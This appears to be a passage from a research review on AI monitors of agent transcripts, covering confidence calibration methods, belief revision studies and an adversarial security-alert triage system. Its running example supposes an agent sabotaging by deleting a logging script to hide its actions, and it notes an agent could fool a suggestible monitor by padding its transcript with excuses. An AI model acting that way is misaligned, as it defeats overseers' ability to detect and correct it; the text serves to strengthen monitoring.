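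*LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) describes a system that likewise chooses scientific experiments to distinguish between its current hypotheses. It recovered more of the hidden mechanisms than earlier methods, with fewer queries, though only in simulations. The number game is also artificial, because its answers are always true and a model can get 45 of them without penalty. Rerunning the nightly job, by contrast, takes time, and a saboteur that suspected a test could produce a misleading result by leaving the logs alone.

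### Evidence that the model does not choose

A monitor that reads a finished transcript can only weigh the evidence already in it. It can't propose a new set of numbers, as a model playing the game can. The game does not measure how well a model weighs the evidence it already has. Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) come closer to measuring this in *DERELAB*. They gave nine models general rules about invented objects, such as that red ones are usually cubic, and asked whether a conclusion followed. They then added facts one at a time, some supporting the conclusion and others overturning it, and asked again after each.

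On one of the two kinds of problem, when GPT-5.1 had just answered yes, it was right 97% of the time if the next fact supported that answer and 3.5% of the time if the next fact should have changed it. Most of the other models were also less accurate when the answer should have changed, though the size of the gap varied widely. On the second kind of problem, in which categories inherit properties from broader ones, GPT-5.1's corresponding scores were 96% and 71%.

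Sadhu and colleagues call this confirmation bias. But a model that never changed its answer would also get every supporting fact right and every overturning fact wrong, so the gap may reflect a general tendency to keep an answer more than a tendency to favor evidence that supports it. Either would be bad in a monitor that forms a suspicion early in a long transcript. Reasoning made a large difference for Qwen3-32B, the only model tested with and without it. On the first kind of problem, the model scored 98% on supporting facts and 31% on overturning ones without reasoning, and 88% and 87% with it.

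Some models seemed to understand the evidence but did not act on it. After each answer, Sadhu and colleagues asked the model whether the new fact had strengthened or weakened the conclusion. GPT-5-mini correctly said "weakened" for 95% of the facts that overturned the conclusion, but gave the right new answer for only 20%. A monitor with this fault could recognize that the developer's request to delete the logging script weakens the case for sabotage, yet still flag the deletion as sabotage.

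Sadhu and colleagues then reversed the order of the two questions for six models, excluding GPT-5-mini. When asked about the fact's effect first, Gemma-4-31B recognised only 26% of the overturning facts as weakening, down from 97%. Its earlier labels had apparently depended on the answer it had just given. Rating the evidence before reaching a verdict, as a monitor might be asked to do, did not make the models more willing to revise. The gap stayed about the same for Gemma-4-31B and grew for the other five, for example from 67 to 82 points for Qwen3-32B without reasoning.

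Explanations of an agent's transcript are harder to check than answers to these problems. Each problem has a provably correct answer, but an agent's own account of why it deleted a file may be false. The models also had to answer only yes, no or unknown, which doesn't test how well they assign probabilities. A model that revised every answer correctly could still give a cause a 95% probability when the evidence supports only 60%.

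## Scoring rival answers to correct a language model's confidence

There are two common ways to get a probability out of a language model. One is to ask for a number from 0 to 100. The other is to show the model an answer, ask whether it is correct, and read off the probabilities that the model assigns to "Yes" and "No" as its next word:

confidence = P(Yes) ÷ [P(Yes) + P(No)]

The second method requires access to the model's word probabilities, which companies don't always provide. Both count as verbalized confidence in this section's main method.

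To compare confidence with accuracy, researchers usually sort answers into ten bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. This average is the expected calibration error, shown here in percentage points. Zero is the best possible score, but a model can get it by giving its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer, which would not help tell right answers from wrong ones.

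### Why the numbers run high and bunch together

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six open models before and after the training that teaches a model to follow instructions. On a four-option multiple-choice test, this training made the models slightly more accurate, but their average calibration error, measured from the probabilities of the four options, rose from about 6 points to 19, and to 22 when the questions were in the usual chat format. The paper cites earlier work in which the scoring model used during training rewarded confident answers whether or not they were right.

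They also found that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own earlier reply than when the same answer appeared in the user's message. On average, the difference was 16 to 27 points, depending on how they measured confidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same effect, with gaps of 8 to 22 points. This is a reason to distrust same-context review, where the verdict appears as the monitor's own earlier reply. Pasting the verdict into a new conversation as someone else's would take almost no effort.

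It wouldn't remove all the overconfidence, though. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about each of the four options separately, the average ratings added up to 198–315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and still 135–243% when they came from the user. People's separate judgments also added up to more than 100% in the support theory experiments.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) traced two small models' inflated confidence in wrong answers to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers. Adjusting ten of them cut the calibration error on one set of factual questions from 49 points to 11 in one model and from 57 to 6 in the other. A company could try this on a monitor it runs itself, but not on one it rents from another company.

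Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models were most overconfident on difficult tests and substantially underconfident on easy ones. Lowering every confidence estimate would therefore make some of them less accurate.

Stated confidence also bunches at a few round numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to rate their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, and each model's three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68% of its answers, and 79% of those answers were right. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and 85% of those answers were right. A scale from 0 to 20 made the ratings slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but raising the bottom of the scale to 60 still left the ratings clustered near the top.

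The way a prompt asks for confidence also affects the ratings. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), 87% of 15,000 answers came with a confidence of 90 or more when the prompt asked for a whole number. Two other formats produced ratings that correlated only weakly with these, and one of the correlations was slightly negative. If a monitor's suspicion scores cluster in the same way, with most flags at 95, an overseer can't use them to decide which flag to read first.

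### Dividing by the rivals

Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, propose a correction called DINCo, short for distractor-normalized coherence. A distractor is a rival answer. The method has six steps:

1. The model answers the question.
2. It generates rival answers. If the software allows, a search picks out several different answers that the model considers likely. Otherwise a prompt asks for a list.
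3. The model rates its original answer and each rival in separate calls, so that no rating can influence another.
4. A small second model judges whether the answers imply or contradict each other. Rivals that duplicate another rival count for less, and so do rivals that could be true along with the original.
5. A program divides the original confidence by the weighted total.
6. The model answers the question several more times, and the program averages the result of step 5 with the share of answers that match the original.

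Step 5 uses this formula:

corrected confidence = c₀ ÷ max(1, c₀ + Σ cᵢ × uᵢ × kᵢ)

Here c₀ is the confidence in the original answer and cᵢ is the confidence in rival i. The weight uᵢ is 1 for a rival that no other rival duplicates and ½ for each of two rivals that mean the same thing. The weight kᵢ runs from 0, for a rival fully compatible with the original answer, to 1, for one that contradicts it.

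The max(1, total) matters when the rivals get low ratings. Suppose the model gives its answer 0.6 and its only rival 0.1. Dividing by the total of 0.7 would raise the answer to 0.86, even though the model may have failed to generate the right rival. Because the formula never divides by less than 1, the answer stays at 0.6, which leaves 0.3 for everything not on the list. But once the total passes 1, the corrected numbers add up to 1 and leave nothing for the catch-all hypothesis, so the method can neglect whatever is missing from the list, as the fault-tree students did.

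One of Wang and Stengel-Eskin's examples asks how many years Mohamed Abdelaziz Djaït served as Mufti of Tunisia. The right answer is three, but GPT-4.1 answered "2" and stated 100% confidence. It then gave 100% to seven of nine other numbers and 80% to the remaining two, so the total was 9.56 and the corrected confidence was 10%.

The calls in step 3 must be separate because a model that rates all the answers in one prompt can use arithmetic to make the numbers add up to 100%, so the total is no evidence of what it knows. Wang and Stengel-Eskin compared DINCo with a prompt that asks for ten guesses and their probabilities together. This prompt had a higher calibration error than DINCo for all seven models they tried on short questions, and for four of the seven it was worse than asking whether the answer was correct. A monitor that has to assign probabilities to several causes might therefore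 do better to rate each cause in a fresh conversation and have a program add up the ratings.

### Accepting claims about unfamiliar things

Wang and Stengel-Eskin attribute the high totals to what they call suggestibility. When a model knows little about a subject, it tends to accept whatever claim the prompt contains. In their example, a model with no information about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. Each rating may be reasonable by itself, since the mention of a year is weak evidence for it, but they can't both be right because they add up to 120%.

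They tested the idea on 1,000 trivia questions with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. It generated ten answers to each question and rated its confidence in each one separately, so the total could be anything from 0 to 10. If the model gave every answer low confidence when it lacked the relevant knowledge, the totals would be lower on questions it got wrong. If its errors came from firm misconceptions, the total would be about 1 whether it answered correctly or not. The totals were higher on the questions it got wrong, as suggestibility predicts. On some of these questions it gave every answer low confidence and the total was close to zero, but on many others the total was very high. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern on harder questions.

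The total could therefore be useful to an overseer even without the division. If a monitor rates sabotage at 0.8 and two innocent causes almost as high, it probably can't tell them apart, so the overseer has reason to examine the transcript as well as lower the score.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin treat each stated confidence as the model's underlying confidence multiplied by an inflation factor, and the division relies on their assumption that this factor is about the same for all the rival answers to one question. The assumption seems fair for two birth years but less obviously so for causes of behaviour, because a monitor prompted to look for sabotage may inflate its confidence in that explanation more than in the others.

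### How much calibration improved

Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested five open models on trivia questions from TriviaQA and two commercial models on SimpleQA, a harder set of short factual questions. The table gives the calibration error in points. "Yes/No" is the uncorrected confidence, and "repeated answers" is the share of repeated answers that match the first.

| Model | Questions | Yes/No | Repeated answers | Division only | DINCo |
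|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | TriviaQA | 38.7 | 23.3 | 8.4 | 17.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 24.0 | 23.6 | 17.1 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | TriviaQA | 15.3 | 12.9 | 19.4 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | TriviaQA | 18.9 | 6.5 | 16.8 | 4.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | TriviaQA | 30.0 | 30.3 | 21.8 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | SimpleQA | 54.7 | 22.0 | 16.4 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | SimpleQA | 40.9 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 8.8 |

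DINCo had a lower error than repeated answers for every model. Division alone was less reliable and did worse than no correction for Qwen3-32B, so the repeated answers contribute a good deal to DINCo. DINCo also worked on longer text, cutting the calibration error for individual claims in short biographies written by Qwen3-8B from 43.3 points to 7.6.

Each method in the table had a budget of ten calls, which DINCo split between five rivals and five repeated answers. This comparison slightly favors DINCo, because each rival also needs a rating, which brings DINCo's total computing to 32% more than that of ten repeated answers. To see whether more repetition would close the gap, Wang and Stengel-Eskin sampled 100 answers per trivia question from Qwen3-8B. Calibration was still worse than DINCo's with ten calls, even though the 100 answers took 7.6 times as much computing. They ran this test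 on only one model and one set of questions.

The weights for duplicates and compatible rivals were very important. Without them, division had an error of 35.8 points on Qwen3-8B, worse than leaving the original confidence uncorrected.

A limitation that matters more for monitoring is that DINCo is worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones when word probabilities are unavailable and the model can only state its confidence as a number. In this setting, DINCo's calibration error for GPT-4.1 was 16.1 points, still better than the 22.0 for repeated answers. But when a right answer and a wrong answer were picked at random, DINCo gave the right one higher confidence only about 61% of the time, compared with 75% for repeated answers and 50% for coin flips. With word probabilities, DINCo's figure was 79%. An overseer who has time to read only the most suspicious flags needs the monitor to rank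 them correctly, so a company without access to word probabilities would do better with repeated answers for that purpose.

### The deleted script again

Suppose a monitor rates three explanations of the deleted logging script in separate conversations. It gives sabotage 0.8, a misread instruction 0.7 and a latency fix 0.5. If the three exclude one another, the total is 2.0 and sabotage falls to 0.8 ÷ 2.0, or 40%. The result depends heavily on the list:

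| List of explanations | Weighted total | Corrected probability of sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| The three as rated | 2.0 | 40% |
| Sabotage and the latency fix can both be true | 1.5 | 53% |
| The two innocent causes are really the same explanation | 1.4 | 57% |
| One far-fetched rival added, rated 0.6 | 2.6 | 31% |
| Five far-fetched rivals added, each rated 0.6 | 5.0 | 16% |

In the second row, the agent may have wanted both to save time and to hide its later actions. The latency fix is then not evidence against sabotage, so it gets a weight of zero. In the third row, the two innocent causes are duplicates, so each gets half its weight.

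The weights don't correct for every kind of overlap. An agent could misread the request and also want to save time, although neither implies the other. Both explanations contradict sabotage, so the formula gives each full weight and double-counts the cases where both are true, which makes sabotage look less likely than it should. The small model that sets the weights may also wrongly score saving time and hiding something as incompatible, since judging this takes some understanding of how agents behave. Wang and Stengel-Eskin suggest using a stronger model for subjects that need expertise.

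A far-fetched rival, such as a garbled file name, should get a rating near zero and barely change the result. But a suggestible monitor might rate it 0.6 just because someone has mentioned it. With five rivals rated this high, a monitor that flags anything above 20% would not flag the deletion. An agent could exploit this by filling its transcript with excuses, if the monitor drew its rivals from those excuses.

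The uneven inflation described above would cause the opposite error. Suppose the monitor's underlying probabilities are 20% for sabotage, 35% for a misread instruction and 45% for a latency fix. If the prompt quadruples the first, doubles the second and barely changes the third, the monitor gives the same ratings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. Dividing each rating by their sum still puts sabotage at 40%, twice its underlying probability.

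Step 6 can undo much of the correction. If the monitor's first verdict and all five repeats are sabotage, the share is 100%, and averaging it with 40% gives 70%. If only four of the six verdicts are sabotage, the average is 53%. Repetition helps when a model's mistakes vary from one attempt to the next, but if a monitor misreads the transcript the same way every time, step 6 would restore most of its confidence.

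### Rivals that somebody else supplies

A designer can also write the rivals and put them in the prompt. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, tested this on nine models and three sets of factual questions, taking the idea from the psychologists who told people to consider the opposite. In one condition, the model answered freely and stated a confidence from 0 to 100. In the other, it chose from the correct answer and three plausible wrong ones, which GPT-4o-mini had written. These are the results on SimpleQA for a smaller and a larger model from each of two families:

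| Model | Accuracy without options | Accuracy with options | Calibration error without options | Calibration error with options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.5% | 47.4% | 75.0 | 32.0 |
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 73.4% | 45.0 | 3.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.8% | 44.0% | 81.0 | 36.1 |
| Llama-3-70B | 12.7% | 55.8% | 76.0 | 23.9 |

The smaller models gained most in accuracy relative to where they started, but the larger ones ended up much better calibrated.

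These gains are weaker evidence about overconfidence than they seem. The prompt told the models that the right answer was among the options, so even a random guess would have been right 25% of the time. Calibration error falls when accuracy rises toward stated confidence, even if confidence doesn't fall. If nearly all of GPT-4o-mini's calibration error was overconfidence, its average stated confidence fell only from about 83% without the options to 79% with them, while its accuracy rose much more. In the experiments by Koriat and colleagues, by contrast, people's confidence did fall when they considered the opposite.

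On the easier TriviaQA questions, the options made two of the largest models slightly worse calibrated. GPT-4o's calibration error rose from 7.1 points to 8.3, and GPT-4-turbo's from 2.5 to 4.8, though both models became more accurate. Chhikara suspects that seeing the right answer on a list made them overconfident in it. The options also led models to some wrong answers. On FaVIQ, the medium-difficulty set, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 776 answers with the options but got 184 wrong that it had got right without them.

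A monitor's designer can't guarantee that its list of possible causes includes the true one. The models Chhikara tested also rarely declined to answer when given options. On SimpleQA, Gemma2-9B did not attempt 33% of the questions without options, but only 2% with them. This is harmless when the list is complete, but a monitor that does the same when the true cause is missing will choose a wrong one instead of saying that none fits.

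Xu, Wang and colleagues report in *Self-Ensemble* that as the number of choices grows, models become underconfident when they are right and overconfident when they are wrong. They address this by splitting the choices into groups and combining the model's predictions. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), reasoning models became less certain as the researchers added up to ten distractors, and less accurate as the distractors became more similar to the question's real content. A monitor that became less certain because of added distractors would not necessarily be better calibrated, since its accuracy might have fallen too.

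### From factual questions to verdicts

A monitor is a kind of language-model judge, a model that evaluates another model's output. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that judges' confidence significantly overstates how often they are right, and proposed combining several judges. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) instead estimates a judge's uncertainty with linear probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity. Neither method involves scoring rival verdicts.

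The evidence for rival answers comes from factual questions. Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested DINCo on trivia, short factual questions, biographies and biomedical questions, and Chhikara also used three sets of factual questions. Neither study tested a judge's verdicts on another model's behaviour.

The method might not work for monitors, because explanations of behaviour can overlap, while a person has only one birth year. A monitor might also be less suggestible, because it has the evidence in front of it and doesn't have to rely on memory, or more suggestible, because a transcript seldom proves what caused an action. A researcher could test this by staging deletions with known causes, having a monitor rate each possible cause separately, and checking whether the ratings add up to more when the monitor's verdict is wrong. If they don't, there is little reason to divide by the total.

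A company that already has such staged cases could skip the rivals and fit a correction curve, which would, for example, replace every stated confidence of 95 with the share of those verdicts that were right. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) examines whether a curve fitted to a judge on one task still works on another, which earlier work on judges' confidence had not tested. Whether the curve carries over is a serious concern for monitors because sabotage staged by researchers may look quite different from sabotage in real use.

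Letting two models argue for different explanations doesn't solve the confidence problem either, at least if they rate the result themselves. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates among ten models, which privately rated their chances of winning after each of three rounds. Only one side can win, so the two ratings should add up to 100%, but both sides tended to rate themselves the likely winner. If one model argues for sabotage and another for a latency fix, their confidence will probably be a poor guide to which is right, and a third model or a person will have to weigh the arguments.

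## Security alerts reviewed by a second model that argues against the first

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) used three models to review computer security alerts. One proposed a verdict, the second looked for faults in it, and the third decided.

A security operations centre (SOC) is a team that watches an organisation's network for break-ins. Detection software raises an alert whenever activity matches a rule. Someone then decides whether to close the alert or escalate it to an analyst for a fuller investigation. Security teams call this first decision alert triage.

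Security alert triage resembles an AI monitor's work because most alerts are harmless and a wrong dismissal may be final. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), analysed 115 million alerts from four years at a US supercomputing centre. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and only about 0.01% were related to a successful attack. About 49% were benign triggers, meaning that a rule correctly matched a suspicious event that had a legitimate reason. The deleted logging script would be a benign trigger if the developer had asked for the deletion.

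Axelsson predicted that analysts overwhelmed by false alerts would miss real ones, a problem that *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) calls alert fatigue. Many centres have turned to software for help. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (SANS Institute, 2026) reports that 79% use AI or machine-learning tools, though only 36% have made them part of a defined workflow.

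### Five ordinary ways to use a model

Tsegai's team built a benchmark called ALERT-BENCH from the recorded activity of a simulated company network. They replayed four days of logs through Wazuh, an open-source security program, which raised alerts about a staged attack and routine activity. In each test, a model receives one alert and tools for searching the surrounding logs. It has to choose what to search for, then dismiss or escalate the alert. The main sample has 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from the attack.

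The researchers first tested five common ways of organising a model's work, all with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The counts below for ReAct and Self-Refine are calculated from the published scores and totals.

| Approach | What the model does | Attacks missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches and decides | 91 | 40.4% |
| ReAct | Makes up to five searches, choosing each in light of the last | 116 | 51.6% |
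| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict | 122 | 54.2% |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 115 | 51.1% |
| Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions | 158 | 70.2% |

The simplest approach missed the fewest attacks and used the fewest tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), about 5,100 per alert compared with 33,400 for CoVe.

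The approaches often missed different attacks. At least one of the five approaches escalated 199 of the 225 attacks, so a team that escalated an alert whenever any of them did would have missed 11.6% of attacks and sent analysts 143 harmless alerts. Most of the attacks that individual approaches missed could evidently be recognised with the same model and search tools.

### Searches that find nothing

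ReAct dismissed 30.3% of attacks when its searches returned at least one record and 98.6% when they returned none. Direct-Prompt's figures were 27.6% and 80.0%. Across the five approaches, 211 of the 602 wrong dismissals came after investigations that found no records.

An empty search is evidence of innocence only if a real attack would probably have left something to find. In the nightly-job case, suppose an overseer searches a separate system log for hostile commands and finds none. If one saboteur in four would have left none, as in the earlier calculation, the probability of sabotage drops from 20% to about 6%. Now suppose the overseer instead searches the agent's own command log for the hours after the deletion. The script that wrote that log is gone, so the search will find nothing whatever the agent did. The empty result looks the same as the first one, but the probability of sabotage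 should stay at 20%.

When most alerts are harmless, a model can make this mistake and still have high overall accuracy. Investigations that found nothing led to 937 correct dismissals and the 211 wrong ones, so a model that treats finding nothing as evidence that an alert is harmless is usually right.

The figures show an association, and some attacks may have been hard both to search for and to recognise. But a comparison of Direct-Prompt and ReAct suggests that the empty searches mattered. On the 120 attacks where both found records, Direct-Prompt escalated 85 and ReAct escalated 79. ReAct did worse overall largely because its searches came back empty more often, and after two empty results it escalated only 11.9% of attacks.

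The models also searched about as much before dismissing an alert as before escalating it, making 0.86 to 1.25 times as many searches depending on the approach. In four of the five approaches, fewer searches succeeded before a dismissal. CoVe, for example, averaged 1.68 successful searches before dismissing and 2.55 before escalating. This partly repeats the earlier finding, since a model that finds nothing tends to dismiss the alert. Still, none of the five designs required a more thorough search before a dismissal, even though a dismissal ends the investigation and an escalation gets a second look.

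### Same-context review

Self-Refine and CoVe both rely on same-context review, and it made both of them worse:

| Approach | Verdicts changed | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right verdicts broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | 95 | 16 | 79 |
| CoVe | 157 | 25 | 132 |

Self-Refine mostly turned dismissals into escalations, and its false alarms rose from 8 to 65. CoVe caught 121 attacks before its review and only 67 after it. Its published scores imply that false alarms also rose, from about 16 to 69, so the checking questions made it worse at both catching attacks and avoiding false alarms.

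In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 verdict changes, the model had found no new records since its first verdict and had only reinterpreted the ones it had. A monitor that lists benign explanations after reaching a verdict, without looking for evidence to tell them apart, could easily change its verdict in the same way.

A more familiar worry about same-context review is that a model will judge its own work too leniently. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate coding and computer-use actions. The models tended to rate an action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own earlier turn than when a user presented it in a new conversation. They rated a working piece of code above a broken one 99% of the time in new conversations, but only 89% to 92% of the time when they had just written the code themselves. In another test, models became five times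 as likely to approve code that followed a planted malicious instruction. More reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias.

Leniency doesn't explain the failures in alert triage, though, because Self-Refine and CoVe changed their verdicts too readily. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, found similar overcorrection on 100 competition maths problems. A model reviewing its own solutions rejected 35% of the correct ones, while a reviewer from another company rejected 2%. The self-reviewer also caught more of the wrong answers (85%, compared with 56%), so it rejected more solutions whether they were right or wrong. Each reviewer saw only the problem and the solution, or the last part of a long solution, so a fresh conversation is evidently not enough to prevent overcorrection, but using a different model may help more.

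The case against same-context review is weaker for ordinary proofreading. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, documents and scripts and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. A review in a new session did clearly better than a second review in the original session, but not clearly better than a single review in the original session. Song first reported a clear advantage over the single review too, but withdrew that claim after excluding a run whose records could not be verified.

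*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) reported that models of that time struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most of the models tested left errors uncorrected in their own output, though they could correct the same errors when they came from someone else.

### The four roles in AIDA

Tsegai and colleagues designed a system called AIDA, short for Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis, to address the three problems. It divides an investigation among four roles:

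1. The Strategist reads the alert, decides what to search for and, after at most five searches, commits to a verdict. It cites its evidence and gives a confidence between 0 and 1.
2. The Executor, an ordinary program with no language model in it, runs the searches. It writes the results in a shared ledger, where nobody can overwrite earlier entries, and records an empty search differently from one that failed to run.
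3. The Adversary sees the verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's private reasoning. It can point out evidence that contradicts the verdict or name missing evidence that might change it, and it rates the strength of its challenge. It can't run searches itself.
4. The Judge weighs the verdict and the challenge against the evidence. It then gives a final verdict or sends the case back with a note of what is missing. An investigation can last up to three rounds.

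The Adversary is instructed to look for real errors and, despite its name, may agree when it finds none.

The Judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert. Dismissal requires either positive evidence of a harmless cause or an investigation complete enough to justify closing the alert. If a case meets neither standard, the Judge can send it back for another round of searching, but in the last round it has to decide. Finding no related events is not enough by itself to dismiss an alert, since a scan of a website may leave no sign except the alert.

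Unequal standards make sense when one mistake costs more than the other. Let p be the probability that an alert is a real attack, M the cost of missing one and F the cost of a false alarm. Dismissing the alert then costs p × M on average, and escalating it costs (1 − p) × F. Escalating is cheaper whenever:

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for escalating is 5%, and an overseer should see the deleted script, with its 20% chance of sabotage. AIDA's Judge doesn't calculate such a threshold. Its instructions only describe a missed attack as substantially worse. The requirement for concrete evidence also makes escalation less likely, because an alert can have a 20% chance of being an attack without any evidence that most people would call concrete.

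### Seven logins in three minutes

The study illustrates the process with an alert about a successful login to a mail server. The Strategist finds seven logins to the same account from one internal address within three minutes. It flags this as too fast for a person and proposes, with a confidence of 0.95, that an attacker is using the account.

The Adversary replies that the ledger contains no failed logins and no logins from outside the company's network. A mail program that keeps reconnecting would produce the same pattern. It rates this challenge at 0.85. The Judge finds no concrete evidence of an attack, considers the search of the account's recent activity complete enough and dismisses the alert, which was indeed harmless.

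Here the Adversary added a benign explanation that was missing from the Strategist's analysis, much as the safeguard is meant to work. But an intruder inside the network who already had the password could also log in seven times without a failure, so the evidence does little to distinguish the two explanations. The Judge's verdict was likely to be right mainly because mail logins are so rarely attacks. All 433 alerts of this type in the sample were harmless.

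### What the Adversary contributed

On the full set of 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attacks (3.1%). It sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts, more than any of the five ordinary approaches, which sent between 8.5% and 14.0%. Attacks made up 18.0% of the sample, and only 12 of the 230 alerts that AIDA escalated were harmless.

The Judge overturned the Strategist's verdict 31 times, each time correctly dismissing a harmless alert that the Strategist had marked for escalation. The Strategist had therefore missed the same seven attacks before the Adversary wrote anything, and the review caught none of them. The Adversary can't have improved the Strategist's searches either, because every investigation ended in its first round. The review's only effect was to cut the number of false alarms from 43 to 12.

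Tsegai and colleagues also removed roles from AIDA and tested each version on a subset of 300 alerts, 54 of them attacks. They summarised the results with the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of escalated alerts that are real attacks:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Roles taking part | Attacks missed (of 54) | False alarms (of 246) | F1 | Tokens per alert |
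|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 4 | 5 | 0.917 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary, with the Adversary deciding | 3 | 9 | 0.895 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 0.946 | 15,383 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 0.952 | 36,988 |

Removing the Adversary lowered F1 from 0.952 to 0.946, which could easily be chance. The version without it missed two fewer attacks and raised three more false alarms, at less than half the cost. Letting the Adversary decide lowered F1 to 0.895, which is harder to attribute to chance. A reviewer assigned to find faults seems to need a separate judge to decide whether they are serious.

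Most of the improvement in the miss rate must have come from the Strategist, which missed only 7% of attacks on its own. Its prompt describes dismissal as the higher-stakes decision and tells it to try different searches when the first ones find little. The prompt also tells it to escalate an alert that contains signs of an attacker's tool, even without other supporting evidence. The Strategist also had the ledger and a budget of five searches. The researchers did not test these features separately, so it isn't clear which helped most. A company could copy all of them into a single monitor's prompt and search tools for about a fifth of the full system's cost.

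Research on legal verdicts suggests that an opposing argument may reduce one kind of error but increase the other. In *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Jeong and Lee, 2026), one model judged criminal cases while a second argued only for the defence. On one set of cases, adding the defence model cut wrongful convictions from 53.2% of innocent defendants to 10.7%, but raised wrongful acquittals from 3.9% of guilty defendants to 33.9%. The average of the two error rates fell from 29% to 22% on that set, but rose from 20% to 22% on a second set. Jeong and Lee describe the defence model as a counterweight that moves the boundary between guilty and innocent verdicts. A model that argued only for benign explanations of security alerts would probably affect a monitor in the same way, leading to fewer false alarms but more missed attacks.

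AIDA's Adversary can argue in either direction, so in principle it could catch a wrong dismissal. The Strategist dismissed only seven attacks, and the Adversary did not strongly challenge any of those dismissals. In three of the seven cases, the log lines were identical to harmless ones except for details such as the time, so the Adversary had little evidence to argue from.

The study therefore offers no direct evidence that arguing the other side reduces missed attacks, but it doesn't rule the idea out. Researchers could test it better by giving the Adversary and the Judge the 91 attacks that Direct-Prompt dismissed, mixed with harmless alerts that it also dismissed. They could then count how many attacks the review caught and how many false alarms it added.

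### How far the results extend

The attacks in the main test were unusually uniform. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two rules about failed requests to a web server, and no harmless alert in the sample came from either rule. A simple program that escalated only the alerts from those two rules would have missed five attacks and raised no false alarms, which is better than AIDA on both counts. The models didn't know this in advance, so they still had to work out that the requests were suspicious. AIDA missed four of the five attack alerts that came from other activity, all of which the simple program would also miss. One of those four was among the two alerts in which the attacker was gaining administrator rights. Five cases are too few to estimate a miss rate.

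Uetz and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Wazuh alerts from the same simulated network. Ranking those alerts by the severity level of the rule that triggered them put a random attack alert above a random harmless one 99% of the time. The same method averaged 72% across all eight of their datasets.

AIDA's designers also adjusted its instructions using 170 other alerts from this simulation. They kept those alerts out of the test, but the instructions may still suit this network better than others. The instructions include advice that an alert's own contents may be the only evidence of a scan. This advice fits the main test well, because nearly all of the test's attack alerts came from scanning a website.

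A second simulation had more varied attacks, including password cracking and data theft. AIDA missed one of the 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms among 317 harmless ones. The Judge again corrected the Strategist on mail logins, in seven cases. These results are encouraging, but both simulations belong to the same family of datasets. If only one alert in 10,000 came from a real attack, as at the supercomputing centre, more than 99% of AIDA's escalations would be false, even at its 1.2% false alarm rate in the main test.

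The choice of model mattered at least as much as the division into roles. On the 300-alert subset, the small open model Qwen3.5 9B missed 7% of attacks, the same as GPT-4.1. GPT-OSS 120B, a much larger model, missed 39%, and Llama 3.1 8B missed 91%. Gemma4 31B missed none, but more than a third of the alerts it escalated were harmless. With extra rounds of investigation, GPT-OSS 120B corrected seven wrong verdicts without changing any right ones to wrong, whereas Llama 3.1 8B corrected 18 but changed 33 right ones to wrong.

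The one attack that AIDA missed in the second simulation was an intruder trying many web addresses to find hidden folders. The Strategist searched for the exact address in the alert, which appeared only once in the scan, and found only the alert itself. Searching for other requests from the same source would probably have exposed the scan. The Adversary could have named this as missing evidence, but both it and the Judge agreed with the dismissal. All three had only that one record, and AIDA's procedure has them test one proposed verdict rather than keep a list of causes that could have produced the record.

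## Security alerts investigated with a running list of causes

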